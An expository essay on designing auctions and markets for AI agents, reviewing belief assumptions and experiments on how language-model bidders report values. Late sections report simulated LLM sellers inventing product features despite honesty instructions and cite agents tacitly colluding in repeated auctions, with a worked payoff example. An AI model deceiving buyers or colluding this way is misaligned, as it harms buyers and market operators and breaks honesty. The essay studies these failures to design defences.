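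Ignoring beliefs also reduces the provider's revenue. A provider that ignores them can still earn more than it would from a plain second-price auction by charging a high agent 7 instead of 4 when the rival reports low. The high agent then gains 3 by telling the truth. Reporting low would give it a half chance of getting the hour for 4, which is also worth 3. Truth is therefore still a dominant strategy, and a price slightly below 7 would make it strictly better when the rival reports low. Average revenue is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 7 a night, which is 0.6 less than the 7.6 earned with the original fees.

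Richer beliefs also make it harder to compare ordinary auctions. Bergemann and Morris's survey describes a 2006 model by Hanming Fang and Morris in which each bidder knows its own value and has a noisy signal of its rival's. In this model, first-price and second-price auctions no longer raise the same average revenue, and either can raise more. AI agents that research their rivals before bidding would also have noisy signals of their rivals' values.

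### The case for dominant strategies

Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely argued in 2007 that a cautious seller should accept the loss of revenue from using a dominant-strategy mechanism. Their seller knows how often each combination of bidders' values occurs but not what the bidders believe, and judges each mechanism by its average revenue under the least favourable beliefs. They proved that, if the distribution of values satisfies a regularity condition, no mechanism does better by this standard than the best dominant-strategy mechanism.

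We can find such unfavourable beliefs for the computing slot. Suppose high agents still think that their rival is high with probability 0.8, but low agents think that their rival is equally likely to be high or low. The provider might attach a bet to the report "low". An agent that reports "low" then pays an amount f if its rival is high and receives f if its rival is low. A low agent expects to break even on the bet. A high agent that reported "low" would expect to lose 0.8f − 0.2f = 0.6f, so the provider could charge high agents 0.6f more without tempting them to lie.

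But low agents are wrong about how often their rival is low. The rival is actually low on 80 per cent of nights, so the provider pays each low agent 0.6f on average. The two types are equally common, and these payments exactly cancel the provider's gains from the other type. With these beliefs, no mechanism earns the provider more than 7 on average.

This is a good argument for a provider that knows nothing about beliefs. It is weaker for one that has questioned copies of the agents and can rule out the worst case. Tilman Börgers raised a different objection: some mechanisms never earn less than the best dominant-strategy mechanism and sometimes earn more. With three bidders, for example, the provider could let two of them bet on the third one's report and take a commission. Their own reports would not affect the bet, so truth would still be best for everyone. If the two bidders agreed about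 the odds, they would not bet, and the provider would lose nothing. The worst-case standard cannot distinguish this mechanism from the simpler one, since both have the same worst case. (As with the earlier bets, at least one of the principals would lose money on average.)

### Mechanisms that need only simple reasoning

Some mechanisms require agents to have beliefs about each other's payoffs but not about each other's beliefs, which places them between dominant-strategy mechanisms and those that rely on full Bayesian equilibrium. In 2019, Börgers and Jiangtao Li called a mechanism strategically simple if an agent can find its best choice from its first-order beliefs about the others' preferences and its certainty that the others are rational. Every dominant-strategy mechanism is strategically simple, and so are many others.

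When a buyer and a seller trade, for example, fixing the price in advance gives both sides dominant strategies but prevents every trade in which the seller's cost is above that price. If the price is 0.5, a buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 don't trade. If the buyer may offer more than 0.5, the seller still has a dominant strategy, which is to accept any price above its cost. The buyer needs only a belief about the cost and confidence that the seller will accept a profitable offer. If it thinks the cost is probably about 0.6, it can offer 0.65, and both sides gain. The seller never does worse than under the fixed price, and the buyer never expects to do worse.

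A strategically simple mechanism suits agents that can estimate a rival's costs but may not reason well about what the rival believes about them. The first-price slot auction is not strategically simple, because an agent's best bid depends on its rival's bid, which depends on the rival's beliefs.

A designer could also assume that agents reason for only a few steps. In a level-k model, a level-0 agent follows a fixed habit, a level-1 agent chooses its best reply to level 0, a level-2 agent its best reply to level 1, and so on. Such agents can avoid the coordination failure in the electronic mail game. Suppose level-0 agents use the new format after sending at least one message. Agent 1, if it is level-1, will then use the format too once it has sent two messages, because it knows that agent 2 has sent at least one.

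Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano showed in 2019 that a rule that must work for level-k agents, whatever the level-0 habit, has to satisfy a condition very close to ordinary Bayesian incentive compatibility. Shallow reasoning therefore does not generally let designers achieve much more. A designer who knew the habit could do more, but would then rely on an assumption about the agents' reasoning instead of one about their beliefs. Types with finite depth can represent such agents in the model, but finding out how deeply a particular AI agent reasons requires testing.

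### Choosing by what the designer knows

The provider can choose its rule according to how much it knows about the agents' beliefs. If the firms' jobs match on 80 per cent of nights, the options for the slot are these:

| What the provider knows | Suitable rule | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's belief is exactly 0.8 | second-price auction, with a charge of 1.6 and a payment of 0.4 | 7.6 |
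| Each agent's belief is between 0.7 and 0.9 | price of 7 against a low rival, with a charge of 0.35 and a payment of 0.15 | 7.2 |
| The possible values, but nothing about beliefs | price of 7 against a low rival, with no fee | 7.0 |
| Neither the values nor the beliefs | second-price auction with no fee | 6.4 |

The second row combines smaller fees with the higher price, so both types still expect to at least break even at every belief in the range. The gain over the third row is only 0.2 a night, which may not cover the cost of questioning the agents, especially if the provider has to question them again whenever a firm changes its model or instructions.

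The rule in the third row also works for an agent that has a rerun, because the agent's belief doesn't affect its report. But the rule accepts only the two listed values, whereas the second-price auction accepts any number as a bid.

A continuous range of values leaves less room for a compromise like the one in the second row. Suppose each type may hold any belief in a small neighbourhood of some fixed belief. An auction that is monotone in the agents' types and truthful for all these beliefs must then be ex post incentive compatible, the same condition that applies when the designer knows nothing about beliefs.

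When values depend on several pieces of shared information, the provider may have no useful ex post incentive compatible mechanism. It then has to assume something about the agents' beliefs. It should choose an assumption it can test by questioning the agents, such as a range for their first-order beliefs, and avoid rules whose outcome depends on higher-order beliefs.

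## Testing the mechanism on actual AI agents

A second-price auction without a fee requires no assumptions about what the agents believe. It still depends on each agent reporting its true value when that is its best strategy, and the provider has to watch an agent bid to learn whether it does.

The tests have a natural order. The provider first assigns each agent a value and checks whether the agent reports it under a rule that makes truthful reporting optimal. Next, it calculates how much the agent could have gained from a different report. It then replaces the assigned value with a real principal's wishes and checks whether the agent knows them. Finally, it repeats the tests with other models and other wordings of the rules.

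### Truthful bids in sealed and rising-price auctions

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four language models in auctions with three bidders. Each bidder's value was a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49, drawn at random and independently of the others. In one version the bidders submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. In the other, a price rose from zero in steps of 50 cents, and each bidder decided at every step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left paid the price at which its last rival had gone. The average differences between bid and value, in dollars, were as follows:

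| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, and they bid closer to their values when the price rose in steps. The averages understate Claude's errors because its high and low bids partly cancelled out. Its sealed bids were typically about 2 away from its value. Some of the models' sealed bids were off by 10 to 20.

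Each bidder also wrote a short plan before bidding, and the plans show where the errors came from. Bidders that planned a specific amount nearly always bid it. The most common plan was to bid a little below the value to leave room for profit, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned to do this in 66 per cent of first-price auctions, 68 per cent of second-price auctions and 60 per cent of auctions where the winner pays the third-highest bid. In a Bayesian game, every player knows how bids determine payoffs and chooses the best bid accordingly, but GPT-4o seems to have used the same habit under all three payment rules.

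### Obvious strategy-proofness

Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in both versions of the auction, so incentives alone cannot explain why the models did better with a rising price. Shengwu Li proposed a stricter condition in 2017 to explain a similar pattern among people. Under this condition, a mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where an agent might first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

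Suppose the hour is worth 10 to a firm. In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding 10 is to gain nothing, while the best result of bidding 7 is to win at a price of zero and gain 10. The honest bid therefore fails Li's comparison. It is still the better bid, but to see this the agent has to compare 10 with 7 against each possible rival bid.

Now suppose the price has risen to 6. If the agent leaves, it gains nothing, and if it stays and plans to leave at 10, the worst it can do is also gain nothing. When the price reaches 10, staying cannot bring a profit, so the agent can safely leave. It doesn't have to consider what its rivals will do at any point.

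In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, bidders could not see when their rivals left, so the improvement did not come from extra information. But Li's condition may not fully explain it. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested the features of rising-price auctions separately in experiments with people. Seeing the price rise and learning when others left both improved bidding, but deciding step by step made no significant further difference.

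Formal game models assume that a player can make every move the rules allow, but an AI agent in a rising-price auction may fail to follow the procedure. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran similar auctions with GPT-5-mini, a model that generates long reasoning before it answers. The model immediately output the best strategy but never completed the price steps, so the study has no bids from it.

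The provider could let such an agent enter a limit and have a program stay in the auction until the price reaches it. This makes the auction sealed-bid again, but the provider can still describe it in terms of a rising price. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid this way, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already bidding close to its values, did not. Zhu and colleagues found that such a description helped Gemma a great deal and harmed Gemini, with no clear effect overall. The provider would have to test the wording on the models it expects to take part.

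### Explaining the rules

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and changed only the explanation. When they told bidders that a bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, the average distance of bids from the true value fell from 3.20 to 1.95. When they also described the two possible outcomes, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, it fell to 1.29. Both improvements are statistically significant on their own, but they narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for all twenty prompts in the study.

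The first prompt improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated the fact that had helped the bidder. Another prompt, to consider the worst case for each possible bid, raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2 to 43 per cent but had no detectable effect on the bids. A provider should therefore judge an explanation of its rules by what agents bid, since an agent can discuss the rules well and still bid badly.

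A similar explanation worked for deferred acceptance, a procedure without payments. Students rank schools, and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected applicants move on to their next choice until there are no more rejections. Honest ranking is a dominant strategy for the students. Acting for four students and four schools, the models put 4.2 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2 per cent when the prompt included an explanation that a rejection only sends the application to the student's next choice. The provider could use deferred acceptance to assign several different hours without charging for them.

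The researchers also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, which asks one student at a time whether a particular school is its favourite among those left. Claude gave a wrong answer in 8.2 per cent of decisions and Gemma in 1.4 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors. We cannot say whether this version works better than asking for a full ranking, because its errors are counted per decision and the ranking errors are counted per pair.

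### Prompts about what other bidders think

Some of the prompts resemble the first steps of a belief hierarchy. In the first-order prompt, Zhu and colleagues asked the bidder what it expected the others to do. In the second-order prompt, they asked what the others thought the bidder would do, and whether that should affect its bid. In the auctions, average underbidding across the four models rose from 2.67 to 3.04 with the first-order prompt and to 3.47 with the second-order one. In the school problem, errors rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.1 and 9.1 per cent respectively, and Gemma's errors rose from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent with the second-order prompt. Gemini was much less affected than the other models, and it improved on some measures.

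These results show that a prompt can make an agent act on beliefs that should not affect its choice. Neither task required agents to reason about types, so the results do not show that agents reason badly about types when types matter. The results also do not count against the designer's own use of types, because the provider can use a type space to choose its rules without asking any agent to think about one.

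One belief prompt seemed to help. It told bidders that everyone was rational and that this was common knowledge, then asked whether all rational bidders would settle on the same strategy. The average distance from the true value fell from 3.16 to 2.13, although this result did not hold up in a stricter statistical check. The plans also mentioned opponents less often. The prompt probably helped because it pointed to an answer that does not depend on any forecast.

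### What a wrong report costs

An agent can bid far from its true value and lose very little. Suppose two honest rivals have values spread evenly from 0 to 49, and an agent with a value of 40 bids 5.3 too low, which was Gemma's average error. The error changes the agent's payoff only if the highest rival bid falls between 34.7 and 40. It costs the agent about 0.43 on average, out of an expected gain of about 8.9. An error of 0.5 would cost less than a cent.

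The designer may care more about this mistake, because the agent loses about a quarter of the auctions it should have won, each time to a bidder who values the item less. Errors harm the allocation most when they differ between agents. If all the bidders lowered their bids by the same proportion, the one who values the item most would still win, and only the seller would be worse off.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two smaller models in second-price auctions among bidders with values of 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with a value of 90 won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. Against a rival bid of 65, any of these bids wins and the bidder pays 65, so the inaccurate bids don't reduce its gain. Against a rival bid of 80, a bid of 75 would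 have lost the auction and missed a gain of 10. A test that checks only who won can miss this difference between the models, so the provider should include rivals with similar values in its tests.

The researchers also found and corrected an error in their program. When an answer gave the bid last, the program had sometimes recorded the first number as the bid, which made Llama 4 Scout look less truthful than it was.

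In a bargaining task, Albayaydh and Zhao asked two agents to divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the reverse values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300. When the agents conversed freely, their agreements were worth about 75 per cent of the maximum, roughly the same as an even split. A fixed format for offers raised this to 84 per cent for Llama 4 Scout but made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

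In theory, bargaining may fall short of a perfect result when both sides have private information. But here each agent could have gained by trading units it cared less about for units it cared more about, and neither had to state its exact values to propose such a trade. Before the bargaining starts, the provider could ask each agent which good matters more to it. The experiment gives little basis for broader claims because it used only two models from one developer, and a third task, with three agents, produced one agreement in 24 attempts.

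### Auctions where beliefs matter

In a first-price auction with three bidders and values spread evenly from zero, each bidder's equilibrium bid is two thirds of its value. GPT-4o bid 82 per cent of its value on average in the first-price auctions that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison. If both rivals also bid 82 per cent of their values, an agent that cut its bids to two thirds of its value would raise its average gain by about 22 per cent.

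Shah and colleagues compared five models with people in several kinds of auction, most recently in a version revised in September 2026. They measured the average distance from the theoretical bid as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are rough, because the researchers reconstructed them from averages in published experiments. Three of the columns show how much depends on the model and the auction:

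| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 14.8 |

GPT-4o and people both did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, but they made different mistakes. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92 per cent of people's untruthful bids were too high, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's were too low. A provider therefore can't rely on human experiments to predict whether software will bid too high or too low.

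GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as the theory predicts when each bidder knew its own value. It did much worse when the item was worth the same to everybody and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that value. In that case, the bidder with the highest estimate has probably overestimated, so a winner that ignores this will tend to pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. The researchers had just 30 of GPT-5-mini's bids for each of these auctions.

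To avoid the winner's curse, an agent has to work out what winning would reveal about the other bidders' estimates, which are part of their types. Falling for the curse is therefore direct evidence about type-based reasoning, unlike the harm from the belief prompts. A Bayesian game assumes that agents make this inference correctly. A provider that doubts this can publish its own estimate of the value, so that each bidder's private estimate matters less, or instead use an ex post incentive compatible rule where one exists.

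None of this shows that models would improve with practice. Shah and colleagues ran repeated sealed-bid auctions in which bidders saw earlier results, and found no meaningful learning. Theorems about convergence to equilibrium assume that agents use earlier results, so the provider should test whether the agents learn before relying on those theorems.

Models can still respond strategically to rules. In a simulated online marketplace, GPT-4o placed 63 per cent of decisive bids in the final period when the auction ended at a fixed time, and 7 per cent when a late bid extended the auction. A provider that wants agents to show their interest early could use the extension rule.

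### Whether the agent knows what its principal wants

In all these experiments, the researchers told each agent what the item was worth to it. A real firm may not tell its agent everything, and the agent may misunderstand what it is told.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a market in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded for a week without asking anyone for approval. In the version whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants said they were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

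One agent bought its person a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic saw this partly as a sign that the agent had understood his tastes. But the agent did not know about the first snowboard, so it probably overestimated what a second was worth to him.

Anthropic measured such errors in a later market, Project Swap, in September 2026. The agents ranked 61 per cent of pairs the same way as the people they represented, whereas guessing would have matched about half. Missing information about what people wanted hurt the results more than poor trading did. Anthropic ran both markets with its own models, and the participants in Project Deal were volunteers from its staff, so independent tests with other people and models would be valuable.

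No auction rule can correct this kind of error, because the agent honestly reports a mistaken belief. Suppose each agent in the slot auction independently mistakes an urgent job for a routine one, or the reverse, on one night in ten. On nights when the firms' jobs differ, both reports are wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the hour goes to the wrong firm. Exactly one report is wrong 18 per cent of the time. The two reports then match, and a coin toss picks the wrong firm in half of these cases. The wrong firm therefore gets the hour on 10 per cent of the nights when the jobs differ.

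The model wrongly treats the agent's payoff here as its principal's gain. The provider can have each firm confirm its agent's report before a bid becomes binding, or ask for the facts that determine the value, such as the job's deadline. Exact figures seem to matter more than a general instruction to bargain hard. In Project Deal, sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

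### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic also ran three versions of Project Deal in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of the four versions, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and the rest used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For items that sold more than once across the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One seller got $65 for a broken folding bike with an Opus agent and $38 from the same buyer with a Haiku agent.

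The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those they got with Haiku.

A Bayesian game allows agents to have different abilities, but it assumes that each makes the best use of those it has. A weak negotiator that accepts $38 when it could have gotten $65 violates this assumption. The provider can choose rules that make skill matter less. In the auctions of Zhu and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst models' average errors fell from 4.8 with sealed bids to 1.1 with a rising price. A posted price would remove haggling between a single buyer and seller, but it would also prevent some worthwhile trades.

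### Newer models and other wordings

Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models because these still made enough errors to study, so the main results do not describe newer models. They also tested the newer GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the standard description of the sealed second-price auction, these models' bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average, so the prompts that had helped the older models had almost no errors left to correct.

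Describing the same auction differently brought back large errors. In the new description, the "price to win" was the highest bid by any other player, and a bidder who offered more would pay that price. This is still a second-price rule, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to 8.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.12 to 2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. In 145 plans, most of them written after this description, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, rather than the second-price auction it was in, and bid accordingly.

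Common knowledge of the rules is such a basic assumption that it is easy to forget when writing a prompt. Before the auction starts, the provider can check that an agent understands the rules by asking it to calculate the winner and the price from a few sets of bids. The provider should also test every new wording, even one that looks clearer to a person.

The principal's instructions can do similar damage. The researchers told some bidders to be averse to risk, and average underbidding by the four older models rose from 2.67 to 4.71. An instruction to seek risk made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 8.40 too high on average. Honest bidding is best in this auction whatever a bidder's attitude to risk, so neither instruction should have changed anything. A firm that tells its agent to "be careful" may lose auctions that it would have been glad to win. (Earlier evidence that a prompt can change a model's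 preferences raises a separate problem, because here the value was fixed and only the strategy changed.)

Even small changes in the setting may affect how an agent bids. Shah and colleagues found that about two thirds of Claude 3.5 Haiku's untruthful bids in a second-price auction were too high. In the other study, which had the same number of bidders and almost the same range of values, the model bid slightly too low on average. The provider should repeat its tests whenever it changes the rules or a firm changes its model or its standard instructions.

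### Penalties when the designer sees only complaints

The provider can check reports about jobs against the jobs that firms later run, but many designers have no such record. An online marketplace, for example, may not know whether a jacket is waterproof. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated sellers that wrote their own product listings. When they faced competition, the models invented features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, even when instructed to be honest.

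The marketplace in this model observes only how often buyers complain. Some deceived buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. If every complaint lowered a seller's reputation by the same amount, honest sellers would lose reputation because of mistaken complaints. Trusted sellers would also get away with more deception, because buyers are less likely to question what they say.

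Yang and colleagues therefore calculate the penalty as

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the general severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that an honest seller would expect. The number λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations.

In the simulation, τ is about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 0.07 is not penalized. At a rate of 0.10, the penalty is 0.025c for a seller with no reputation and 0.115c for one with a perfect reputation. This difference is right if buyers deceived by an unknown seller are 4.6 times as likely to complain as buyers deceived by a fully trusted one.

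The marketplace can estimate τ from the complaint rates of its least criticised sellers, provided that enough sellers are nearly honest. It cannot estimate λ from complaints, because it never learns which buyers were deceived. Yang and colleagues assume a value of λ for the simulation and suggest using audits in future work. Audits would be well worth their cost to a real marketplace, because without them the penalty depends on a guess about the buyers who stay silent. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices but did not think their deals unfair, which suggests that people who are harmed may not complain.

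The penalty's effect also depends on sellers connecting lost sales with their own false claims. To help them do so, Yang and colleagues added a short note to a seller's prompt whenever its reputation fell, asking it to reconsider what it had been doing. They report that models then invented far fewer features than when lying had no effect on their reputation. Simply stating the penalty rule in the prompt did not lead the models to reason about their own mistakes in the same way.

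Incentive compatibility assumes that an agent changes its behaviour when honesty gives it a higher payoff, but these sellers did so only after a reminder. A real marketplace does not control the prompts of other firms' agents. It could put the reminder in the message that reports a lower rating, but it would have to test whether outside agents heed it.

### Agents that meet repeatedly

Most of the auction experiments above were single auctions, so they could not test whether agents would learn to keep prices down together. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which language-model agents that met in repeated auctions came to collude without an explicit agreement. The payoffs in the slot auction show why this is possible.

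Suppose both agents report "low" every night in the second-price auction without a fee. A high agent then wins half the time at a price of 4 and gains 3 on average. If it reported "high" instead, it would win for certain and gain 6, which is 3 more. But if its rival responded by bidding honestly from then on, the agent's average gain on each later night would fall from 1.5 to 0.6. After four such nights, it would have lost more than the extra 3, so two agents that expect to meet for longer than that have a reason to keep reporting "low". If they do, the provider earns 4 a night instead of 6.4.

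The rule that charges a high agent 7 against a low rival makes collusion even easier. An agent that breaks the arrangement gets 3, the same as if it had continued, so it is an equilibrium for both agents to report "low" even if they meet only once. A provider that chose this rule to raise its average revenue from 6.4 to 7 might end up with 4. A price slightly below 7 would give an agent a reason to break the arrangement in a single auction, but little reason if the agents meet often.

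The calculation for one night treats each auction as a separate game, which is wrong when agents remember each other. The provider can test for collusion by running the same agents against a new rival every night and then against the same rival for many nights. If reports of "high" become rarer only when the rival stays the same, the agents are probably colluding.

The provider can make collusion harder by changing who bids against whom and hiding the agents' identities. It can also stop publishing the reports. A losing agent then cannot tell whether its rival reported "high" or won a coin toss, so it will take longer to notice that the collusion has broken down.
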